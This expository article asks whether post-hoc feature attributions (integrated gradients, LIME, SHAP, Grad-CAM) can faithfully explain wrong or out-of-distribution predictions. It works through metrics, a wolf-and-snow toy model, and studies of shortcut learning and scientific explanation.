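# Whether post-hoc explanations can be faithful when a model's predictions are unreliable or out of distribution

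## What post-hoc explanations are and what makes one faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of one prediction, computed from a trained machine-learning model without changing it. Modern models have millions or billions of parameters, and their builders cannot tell why a model made a decision by reading those numbers. A post-hoc method takes the model and one input, probes or differentiates the model, and returns a description of what the prediction was based on, usually a score for each part of the input. Engineers can also design a model to be interpretable from the start, such as a text classifier that picks out a few words and predicts from those alone, but many models are not built this way, and post-hoc methods are used to explain them.

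A clinician might use a post-hoc explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to find the misleading feature behind an error (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and some have proposed using post-hoc methods to write these notices. All of these uses require the explanation to be accurate about the model, a property researchers call faithfulness.

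### The classifier, the input and the two classes

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and gives each class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$, usually a probability. The features $x_i$ may be pixels, words or the columns of a table. The predicted class, $\hat{y}$, is the class with the highest score, and that score is the model's confidence. A prediction is correct when $\hat{y}$ matches the true class, $y$.

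*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, includes a photograph of an octopus on the sea floor. The image classifier VGG-16 labels it "eel" with a probability of 70%. Molnar ran three explanation methods on the picture, and each returned a heat map for "eel", just as each returned one for the correct label on a picture of a bowl of ramen.

The user of an explanation method has to choose which class to explain. Usually it is $\hat{y}$, the class the model predicted. For a misclassified image, the user could instead look for evidence for the true class $y$, and the result may be quite different. *PhaseWin* (2026), which introduces a search method for image explanations, includes a test on misclassified images with the wrongly predicted class as the target, to find the regions that supported the error.

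### Four ways to compute an attribution

A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature $i$ a score $\phi_i$ for its contribution to the output $f_c(x)$. Four methods are common in the literature.

The simplest uses the **gradient**, the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient heat map shows the derivative of the network's score with respect to each feature of the input $x$. A large value means that a small change in feature $i$ would move the score a lot, but the gradient can miss the effect of larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the only input receives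 no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to measure contributions. For images this is often a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

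In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is 1/2. The attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the full rise in the output. The method's attributions always add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, $\sum_i \phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no derivatives and so works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. LIME makes many variants of the input by switching pieces off at random, runs the classifier on each variant, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. Write $m$ for the list of zeros and ones that records which pieces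 are present, and $z_m$ for the corresponding variant. LIME then looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_m \pi_x(z_m)\,\big(f_c(z_m) - g(m)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(m) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i m_i$$

The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for variants closer to $x$, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of pieces in the explanation small. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. Ribeiro and his co-authors ask only for local fidelity, meaning that $g$ should behave like $f$ near $x$. They concede that if $f$ is highly nonlinear even near $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though one can still measure how well $g$ fits the variants.

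**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, treats the features as players in a cooperative game who share a payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the score that one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. The attribution of feature $i$ is its Shapley value, a formula from 1953:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

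Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket on the right is the change in the expected score when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, if features are added in random order, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is thus the average change in the expected score when a feature is added. The values add up to $f_c(x)$ minus the model's average prediction, so they satisfy completeness with an average in place of a single baseline input. Calculating them exactly requires $2^d$ values of $v$, so programs usually estimate them, for example with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights.

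These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 of the credit. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changes along the path. Both answers are correct for their own baselines. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients credits $x_1$ alone, whereas the Shapley approach gives each feature 1/2. The differences are large on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

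The true class $y$ appears in none of the four formulas. A program can evaluate them for any input that the classifier accepts.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction on which most later work relies. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will produce plausible sentences about a classifier's decisions, but those sentences may be unrelated to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but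 false explanation.

The correctness of the prediction is separate from both. A prediction is correct if $\hat{y}$ equals $y$, whereas an explanation is faithful if it matches what $f$ did, regardless of $y$. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the three differ. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. For one of its predictions, LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation is absurd as an argument about religion, but it seems to be a fair description of what the classifier had learned.

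Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine the opposite case, in which unfaithful explanations help users. An explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. They also rule out human ratings of the explanations and any use of correct labels, arguing that wrong predictions need interpreting as much as right ones.

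More recent experiments support treating these properties separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training objectives in a controlled setting where an image classifier could take a shortcut. Some objectives made the explanations more plausible but raised faithfulness less consistently. Another could make the classifier more robust against the shortcut while lowering the faithfulness score. The names for faithfulness vary. Many authors call it "fidelity", and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points to a list of twelve desirable properties of explanations that calls it "correctness", meaning the correctness of the explanation and not of the prediction.

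Nobody can directly observe a model's "reasoning process" and compare an explanation with it, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem because test results vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts a stricter definition. It requires attribution scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, for instance by masking words. It also requires the interventions to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training.

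Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that any explanation simpler than the model will be inaccurate somewhere, so they see little use in finding counterexamples to prove that a method is not perfectly faithful. They would rather know how faithful it is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space. On that view, a method could be faithful enough on familiar inputs but not on others.

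### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two indirect tests are now standard for text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them in this form as part of a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation selects, for example the ten words with the highest attributions. Let $x_R$ be the input with only those features kept, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input with those features removed. Then

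$$\text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_{\setminus R})$$

For example, a classifier might label a film review "positive" with a confidence of 0.90. If its confidence in "positive" is 0.85 given only the selected words and 0.30 given only the rest of the review, sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$ and comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60$. The low sufficiency score is good because the selected words nearly reproduce the prediction by themselves, and the high comprehensiveness score is good because it shows that the model relied on those words. Both scores are calculated for the predicted class $\hat{y}$, so they would be the same if the review were actually negative. Researchers can still score explanations of right and wrong answers separately, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does for models that answer questions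 about images.

The number of words to select is a free choice, and DeYoung and colleagues average over several, from the top 1% to the top 50%. Both tests also query the model on ablated inputs, which are copies of $x$ with features removed or replaced. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) points out that these inputs are often unlike anything in the training data.

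Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale, which matters when comparing their results. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the drop in confidence from 1, so higher is better and the film review's 0.05 becomes 0.95. They also rescale both measures by the model's behaviour on an empty input, because a personal-attack classifier that predicts "no attack" when given no text makes an empty explanation of that prediction look perfectly sufficient. If the film classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.20 on an empty review, the rescaled sufficiency would be $(0.95 - 0.30)/0.70 \approx 0.93$ and the rescaled comprehensiveness $0.60/0.70 \approx 0.86$. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use this reversed and rescaled version, whereas Hase and colleagues keep the original direction.

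An explanation can pass the sufficiency test and fail the comprehensiveness test. One comment in Carton and colleagues' data contained two insults, and the human annotator had marked only one. The marked insult was enough for the classifier to make its prediction, so it scored a perfect 1.0 for sufficiency on the reversed scale. Removing it barely changed the classifier's output, because the other insult was still there, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: what claim to read into an explanation, which altered inputs to test it on, and how to combine the results. A good score on one measure is therefore evidence of faithfulness in the specific sense that measure tests.

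### Four ways a prediction can be unreliable

A prediction is reliable if there is good reason to expect it to be correct. High confidence alone is a poor reason. VGG-16 was 70% confident in its incorrect prediction of "eel" but only 50% confident in its correct prediction of "soup bowl".

The simplest case is a **wrong** prediction, $\hat{y} \neq y$, though people may learn this only later or never, since the true class is usually unavailable when a model is in use. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts the causes by where the defect is. It may be in the training data, as when every bird in the pictures appears against a blue sky and the model learns to rely on the sky. It may be in the model itself, as when a software bug resets some of its weights. Or it may be in the input the model receives during use.

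Sometimes **the classes are ambiguous**. A handwritten digit may lie halfway between a 1 and a 7, and a review may praise the acting but criticize the script. Even the best possible classifier will get some of these wrong. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026) describes as randomness from overlapping classes or noisy labels. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not reduce it, but measuring additional features of each example might. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a lack of relevant training data and should shrink as more of that data is collected.

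The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful, but it is ambiguous and does not cover every case. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply these terms to language models, considers a case where only two candidate models remain, each certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among candidates, but close to zero if it depends on how many candidates are left. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither aleatoric nor removable by any amount of data from the setting where the model is in use, even though a single observation of another kind would resolve it.

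An input may also be **out of distribution**, or OOD, meaning it is unlike the data on which the model trained. The model then has no record on similar cases, which is the usual reason to trust a prediction, but the prediction can still be right. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a language model to recognise the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and then tested it on Yelp reviews. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, fell only from 90.1 to 87.9. The score of a model they trained on reviews of digital music fell further, from 70.6 to 61.2, when they tested it on reviews of musical instruments.

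Finally, somebody may have **manipulated the input**. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers can also target the explanation, changing which pixels the heat map highlights without changing the prediction.

One prediction can fall under several of these headings. The octopus is not among VGG-16's thousand classes, so the picture was OOD and the answer was bound to be wrong. Researchers working on failure detection long studied such cases separately. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) brought methods from four research communities into one benchmark, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing classifiers on misclassified and OOD inputs together, because that is closer to real use.

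The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP return a complete set of scores even when a model answers wrongly, guesses or responds to a doctored image, and those scores have the same form as the scores for a sound prediction. The model still computed each of these outputs from its input, so there is a computation to explain, although some people hold that an explanation of a wrong prediction is meaningless. The questions are whether the scores describe that computation accurately and whether anyone could tell if they did not.

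## Faithful explanations of wrong predictions

The argument that explanations of wrong predictions are meaningless has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc method returns an explanation whether or not the predicted class is correct.
2. An explanation of something false explains nothing.
3. Therefore, attributions for wrong predictions are meaningless.

The first premise is correct, since the methods never use the true class. The second sounds reasonable, and it has influenced how researchers test explanation methods. For example, *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) scores explanations only where the prediction is right.

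They wanted a way to settle disagreements between methods. On a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, LIME and SHAP named different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous ones, and nobody could say which method was right. Yalcin and his co-authors therefore generated strings of symbols by a known rule, so that they knew in advance which symbols were responsible for each label. In a small example, a string consists of four two-digit blocks, and it is positive if any block occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 contains the block 00 three times, so it is positive, and the correct explanation is those six zeros. If $e$ is the correct set of $k$ symbols and $e'$ is the set that a method selects, the method's score is the share of correct symbols that it finds:

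$$k\text{-accuracy} = \frac{|e \cap e'|}{k}$$

They calculated this score only for strings that the classifier had correctly labelled positive, both to separate the explanation method's performance from the classifier's and to avoid "meaningless explanations for wrong predictions".

Under their definition, an explanation accounts for the label that the rule assigns, regardless of the classifier's output. If the rule labels a string negative, no set of symbols in it makes it positive, so there is no explanation to find when a classifier wrongly predicts "positive". Their exclusion of wrong predictions follows from this definition.

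### Explaining the animal and explaining the prediction

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf". The question "Why did the model predict 'wolf'?" has an answer, because the model did make that prediction, whereas "Why is this a wolf?" has none, because the animal is a husky. In the same way, an accident investigator can explain why a pilot believed the plane was at 5,000 feet when it was at 500. The pilot did hold that belief, and a faulty altimeter may be the reason.

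The second premise is therefore acceptable if it means that nobody can explain a fact that does not exist. The conclusion still does not follow, because a post-hoc explanation explains why the model produced its output, and the model did produce that output even if it is wrong.

A small model shows how exact such an explanation can be. Let "snow" and "pointed ears" each be 1 if the photograph contains them and 0 if it does not. The model predicts "wolf" when the following score is positive and "husky" otherwise:

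$$\text{score} = 3 \cdot \text{snow} + 1 \cdot \text{pointed ears} - 2$$

A husky with pointed ears on snow scores $3 + 1 - 2 = 2$, so the model wrongly predicts "wolf". The baseline, with both features at 0, scores −2. Integrated gradients attributes 3 to snow and 1 to pointed ears. Shapley values for the same baseline are identical, because each feature adds the same amount whatever the value of the other. These attributions explain the wrong prediction exactly. They sum to 4, the full rise from −2 to 2, and they match the effect of removing each feature. Removing the snow lowers the score by 3, to −1, and changes the prediction to "husky". Removing the pointed ears lowers it by 1, to 1, and the prediction stays "wolf".

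A wolf with pointed ears on snow has the same feature values as the husky, so the model performs the same arithmetic and the attributions are again 3 and 1, but this time the prediction is right. Because the two computations are identical, if the explanation is faithful for the wolf, it is also faithful for the husky.

Some errors are harder to see in the attributions. A wolf on grass scores −1, so the model predicts "husky". Relative to the all-zero baseline, pointed ears gets 1 and snow gets 0, so the attributions don't show that the missing snow caused the error. If the baseline is instead a wolf on snow, snow gets −3 and pointed ears gets 0, which makes the cause obvious. Both explanations are exact, but only the second helps much in finding the error. Yalcin and colleagues ran into a similar problem with negative strings, which are negative because they lack the required symbols, not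 because of any symbols they contain.

Explanations can also be unfaithful for right and wrong predictions alike. Suppose a defective method gives snow 0 and pointed ears 4. These numbers also sum to 4, so they satisfy completeness, but they misdescribe the model. There are then four combinations:

| | Right prediction: a wolf on snow | Wrong prediction: a husky on snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful: snow 3, ears 1** | The user learns that the model is right for a bad reason. | The user learns what caused the error. |
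| **Unfaithful: snow 0, ears 4** | The user believes that the model recognises wolves by their ears. | The user blames the ears and tries to fix the wrong thing. |

A developer who believed the explanation at the bottom right might add more pictures of huskies with pointed ears to the training data. If none of those huskies were on snow, the new pictures would do little to reduce the model's reliance on snow.

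### Experiments on misclassified images

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a real classifier that was deliberately built with this flaw. Its training set was 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky.

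Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. LIME's explanation of the misclassified husky showed the snowy background. After the students saw the explanations for all ten pictures, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small and had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from having a second look. It also did not measure how often people notice errors with less obvious causes. But the classifier's answers on the 60 further photographs varied with whether snow was present, which is independent evidence that the explanation was accurate.

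The same researchers also used LIME to explain a mistake by Google's Inception network, which gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a probability of 32% for "electric guitar" and 24% for "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard as the evidence for "electric guitar". Since both instruments have a fretboard, the researchers thought the explanation should increase trust in the network even though its top answer was wrong. An explanation can thus help distinguish an understandable mistake from a sign of a serious flaw.

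More recent work routinely tests explanation methods on errors. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) studies class activation maps, a family of heat maps for image classifiers. A network's later layers contain grids of numbers that record where in the image the network detected different patterns. Grad-CAM, the best-known method in the family, weights each grid by its average gradient with respect to the class score, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part. When the network ResNet-18 correctly identified a tiger shark, the map covered the whole body, but when it mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the map for "hammerhead" covered the tail.

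Cai suggests that a user might infer from this that the tail resembles a hammerhead's. That is a reasonable guess, but the map shows only where the evidence was, not what the network detected there. Maps for different classes can also look very similar, as in the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of heat maps for "husky" and "flute" on an image of a husky. Someone would have to alter the tail and run the network again to confirm the guess.

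Cai also notes that many earlier evaluations either explained the true class or left out misclassified images. Explaining the true class mixes the model's accuracy into the explanation method's score. In a sufficiency test, for example, the result for a class the network rejected depends partly on how badly the network misjudged the image. Cai therefore explains the predicted class for all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. ResNet-18 classifies 69.76% of them correctly, so roughly 15,000 of the explanations for its predictions were of errors. Showing the network only the region that Grad-CAM highlighted reduced its confidence by 19% on average, compared with 71% for maps with random weights. These averages combine right and wrong predictions, so Grad-CAM could still have done worse on the errors.

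Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, do report separate results for errors. Their method, FaithTrace, explains an image classifier's predictions in short phrases. A language model and a vision-language model first propose 130 candidate phrases for the class in question. FaithTrace then uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space, to work out how the classifier's internal features $z$ would have to change to match each phrase $t$ more closely. Write $\hat{v}_t$ for the direction of that change, scaled to length 1, and $g_c(z)$ for the classifier's score for class $c$. The directional score of the phrase is

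$$\nabla_z\, g_c(z)^{\top} \hat{v}_t$$

which is the rate at which the class score rises as the features move towards the phrase. A negative value means that the phrase counts against the prediction. FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest scores.

In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Two older methods explained the error with "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Both phrases would fit almost any bird, and their directional scores were slightly negative, at −0.009 and −0.011. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", with a score of 0.059. Most of the heron pictures in the training data show wetlands, so the classifier may have learned to associate that background with the bird.

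Yamauchi and colleagues scored explanations of 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. They also scored 1,000 images that they had not sorted by correctness. For FaithTrace's three best phrases per image, the results were:

| Classifier | Mean score, unsorted images | Mean score, errors | Negative scores, unsorted images | Negative scores, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.132 | 0.190 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
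| ResNet-50 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 1.183 | 1.700 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT | 0.122 | 0.130 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 6.9% | 2.0% |

For all five classifiers, the scores are slightly better for errors than for correct predictions. One would expect them to be worse if explanations of wrong predictions were meaningless. Positive scores were also not automatic, since between 59% and 74% of the scores were negative when the researchers picked candidate phrases at random for the misclassified images.

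The comparison with other methods is less informative, because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. A high score also shows only that more of some feature would raise the class score, not that the feature produced the prediction. The candidate phrases describe the predicted class, so "wetland habitat" could describe herons well in general without having misled the classifier in this photograph. Putting the jay against a dry background and rerunning the classifier would test this more directly.

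Other methods trace an error back to the training data. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate which training examples influenced a vision-language model's answer, and through which concepts. They compare one correct and one incorrect answer to questions about images. For the incorrect answer, the influence was concentrated on conspicuous visual evidence associated with the mistaken answer. Two examples cannot show how often this happens. The evidence that the concepts matter to the model's answers in general is stronger. Removing the 256 most influential internal features from the model Gemma changed 38.3% of its answers, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%.

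### Why accurate models seem to have better explanations

Two studies report that more accurate models have better explanations, which might seem to support the original argument. In Yalcin and colleagues' experiments with artificial strings, the classifier's performance correlated with the accuracy of its explanations, at 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. Jia, Frank and colleagues found similar correlations for seven image-recognition networks and four explanation methods in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*.

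Jia and colleagues used two datasets. One contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, each with a box drawn around the bird. The other contains 534 photographs, some of which include kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and experts had marked the pixels that belong to the trees. The researchers measured the quality of an explanation as the probability that a randomly chosen pixel in the marked area has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They averaged this score over all the test images, including those the network had misclassified.

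Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 on the birds, depending on the explanation method, and from 0.67 to 0.79 on the trees. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.754 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the bird results and only one of the four tree results does. The pattern also has exceptions. VGG-11 was more accurate than SqueezeNet on the birds (72% against 61%), but its explanations from one of the methods, Guided Grad-CAM, scored lower (0.526 against 0.678). Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training, and accuracy and explanation quality were positively correlated in every case.

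Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations of wrong predictions are unfaithful, because neither study compared the explanations with what the models had done. Write $R(f, x)$ for the features that model $f$ really relied on for input $x$, $E(f, x)$ for the explanation, and $A(x)$ for the expert's annotation. Both studies measure a version of

$$\text{quality} = \text{agreement}\big(E(f, x),\, A(x)\big)$$

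If the method is perfectly faithful, $E(f, x) = R(f, x)$, and the quality becomes the agreement between $R(f, x)$ and $A(x)$. This measures how much the model relies on the evidence the expert thinks it should use. Models that rely on the right evidence will tend to be more accurate, so a perfectly faithful method would produce the correlation too.

Suppose an expert marks the animal in each photograph given to the wolf model. A faithful explanation of that model assigns 1 of the 4 points of credit to the animal's ears and 3 to the snow, so only a quarter of the credit falls on the animal. If a more accurate model relies entirely on the shape of the muzzle, a faithful explanation of it gives the animal all the credit. The second model has higher accuracy and higher "explanation quality", but the explanations of both models are perfectly faithful.

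Leaving out the wrong predictions, as Yalcin and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a classifier labels every string that begins with 11 as positive, and is right about 11000000. A faithful explanation that has to list six of the eight symbols must include both ones, because the classifier used only those. That leaves room for only four of the six zeros, so its $k$-accuracy is 4/6, the lowest score possible. An unfaithful explanation that lists the six zeros gets a perfect score. The correlation they reported may also have another cause, since more complicated rules made both the classification and the explanations less accurate.

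Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that comparing an explanation with outside annotations tests its faithfulness only if the model already reflects the world accurately. If it does not, a mismatch may come from an error in the model or in the explanation.

Annotations can still be useful for judging models. Jia and colleagues chose among the saved training versions of each network using a weighted average of accuracy and explanation quality on a small validation set. For six of the seven networks, the version chosen with the best weighting was more accurate on the test images than the version chosen by accuracy alone, though by less than one percentage point. This suggests the explanations contain some information about what the networks had learned.

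A better test of faithfulness uses a model whose workings are already known. The LIME paper describes such a test, using logistic regressions and decision trees trained on product reviews and limited to at most ten words for any prediction. The test measured how many of the words a model had used appeared in LIME's explanation. On average across all the test reviews, including those the model misclassified, LIME found more than 90% of them. The test compares the explanation with the model, so the model's accuracy is not part of the score. But these models were very simple, and nobody has a comparable record of what a large neural network uses to make a prediction.

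### From the model to the world

If an explanation of a wrong prediction describes only the model, one might expect an explanation of a right prediction to describe the world as well. Oh and Jin argue that it does not, even when the model is highly reliable. Scientists increasingly train a model to predict some phenomenon, use a post-hoc method to find the features it relies on, and treat those features as clues to how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin represent this as a chain:

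$$\text{phenomenon } f \;\leftarrow\; \text{model } h^* \;\leftarrow\; \text{explanation } g^*$$

(In their notation, $f$ is the phenomenon, not the model.) The first link is reliability, which means that the model's predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes, and the second is faithfulness. Neither involves comparing the model's internal organisation with the phenomenon's, so a scientist who makes both links perfect still has not checked whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

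DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but heat maps showed that they relied partly on the image edges and on laterality markers, the labels for the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped the networks tell the sources apart. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps were faithful throughout, including when the diagnoses were right, but they did not distinguish markers from signs of disease. To do that, the researchers needed to know what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

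Testing at new hospitals exposed those shortcuts, but it cannot expose every shortcut. In Oh and Jin's second case, a feature accompanies the disease in every population available for testing. They suggest that the way patients are positioned for the X-ray may be such a feature. A model that relies on positioning and one that detects the disease would make the same predictions on all the available data, so researchers could not tell them apart however much of that data they had. A single sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients would be enough to distinguish them, but by assumption the data contain no such patient. Researchers would have to create or seek out such a case, for instance by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way.

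In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no shortcut. Its internal workings may still differ from those of the phenomenon, because different procedures can give the same outputs. For example, one program might find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, and another by calculating $(a + b + |a - b|)/2$. A faithful description of the steps in one would be false of the other. Scientists could try to rule this out by building known causes into the model. Oh and Jin reply that the scientists would then have supplied that structure themselves rather than learned it from the model.

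Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation cannot establish how a phenomenon actually works. The combination can suggest how it might work, provided scientists also have outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin's conclusion is about mechanisms, and they accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions without any explanation.

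*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), an earlier paper by one of the two authors, is more optimistic about what explanations can contribute. It responds to critics such as Rudin, who argue that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model, while a simpler one must be partly false. Some philosophers hold that only true statements can provide understanding, but Oh sides with those who think a useful approximation can be enough, noting that scientists routinely learn from simplified models. The paper proposes a standard called "bounded factivity", under which an explanation may simplify as long as its users know the limits within which it holds and test what it implies.

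Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. The explanations drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the cell clusters that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index. The explanations suggested what to measure, but the evidence came from the measurements, which is consistent with the limited role that Oh and Jin later allow explanations. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies on a single case study and that it does not specify how accurate an explanation has to be.

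This defence differs from the argument about wrong predictions because it concerns explanations that are themselves partly false, whether or not the prediction is correct. "Mainly the snow" is a simplified explanation of why the model called the husky a wolf. It leaves out the ears but correctly implies that removing the snow would change the answer. "The ears" is also short, but it falsely implies that removing the ears would change the answer. Oh also assumes that the model is a good approximation of the phenomenon, so most of the defence does not apply to unreliable models. The part that does apply is Oh's argument that a model's flawed reasoning is worth explaining because people can learn from it about the model's limitations and about confounding factors in the data.

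The original argument still holds against using explanations as evidence that a prediction is correct. An attribution for "wolf" is not a reason to believe that the animal is a wolf, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The attributions are 3 and 1 for both the wolf and the husky, so they cannot help anyone tell the two apart. A user who knows that snow is not part of a wolf can still infer from the 3 for snow that the prediction deserves less trust, but only if the 3 accurately describes the model.

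## Attributions that stay the same when the model or the answer changes

Some explanation methods return nearly the same heat map whatever the model computed. Such a map cannot explain what caused an error or a correct prediction. The nearly identical maps for "husky" and "flute" mentioned earlier, both for the same picture of a husky, come from Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Both maps indicate which part of the picture the network used, but not how.

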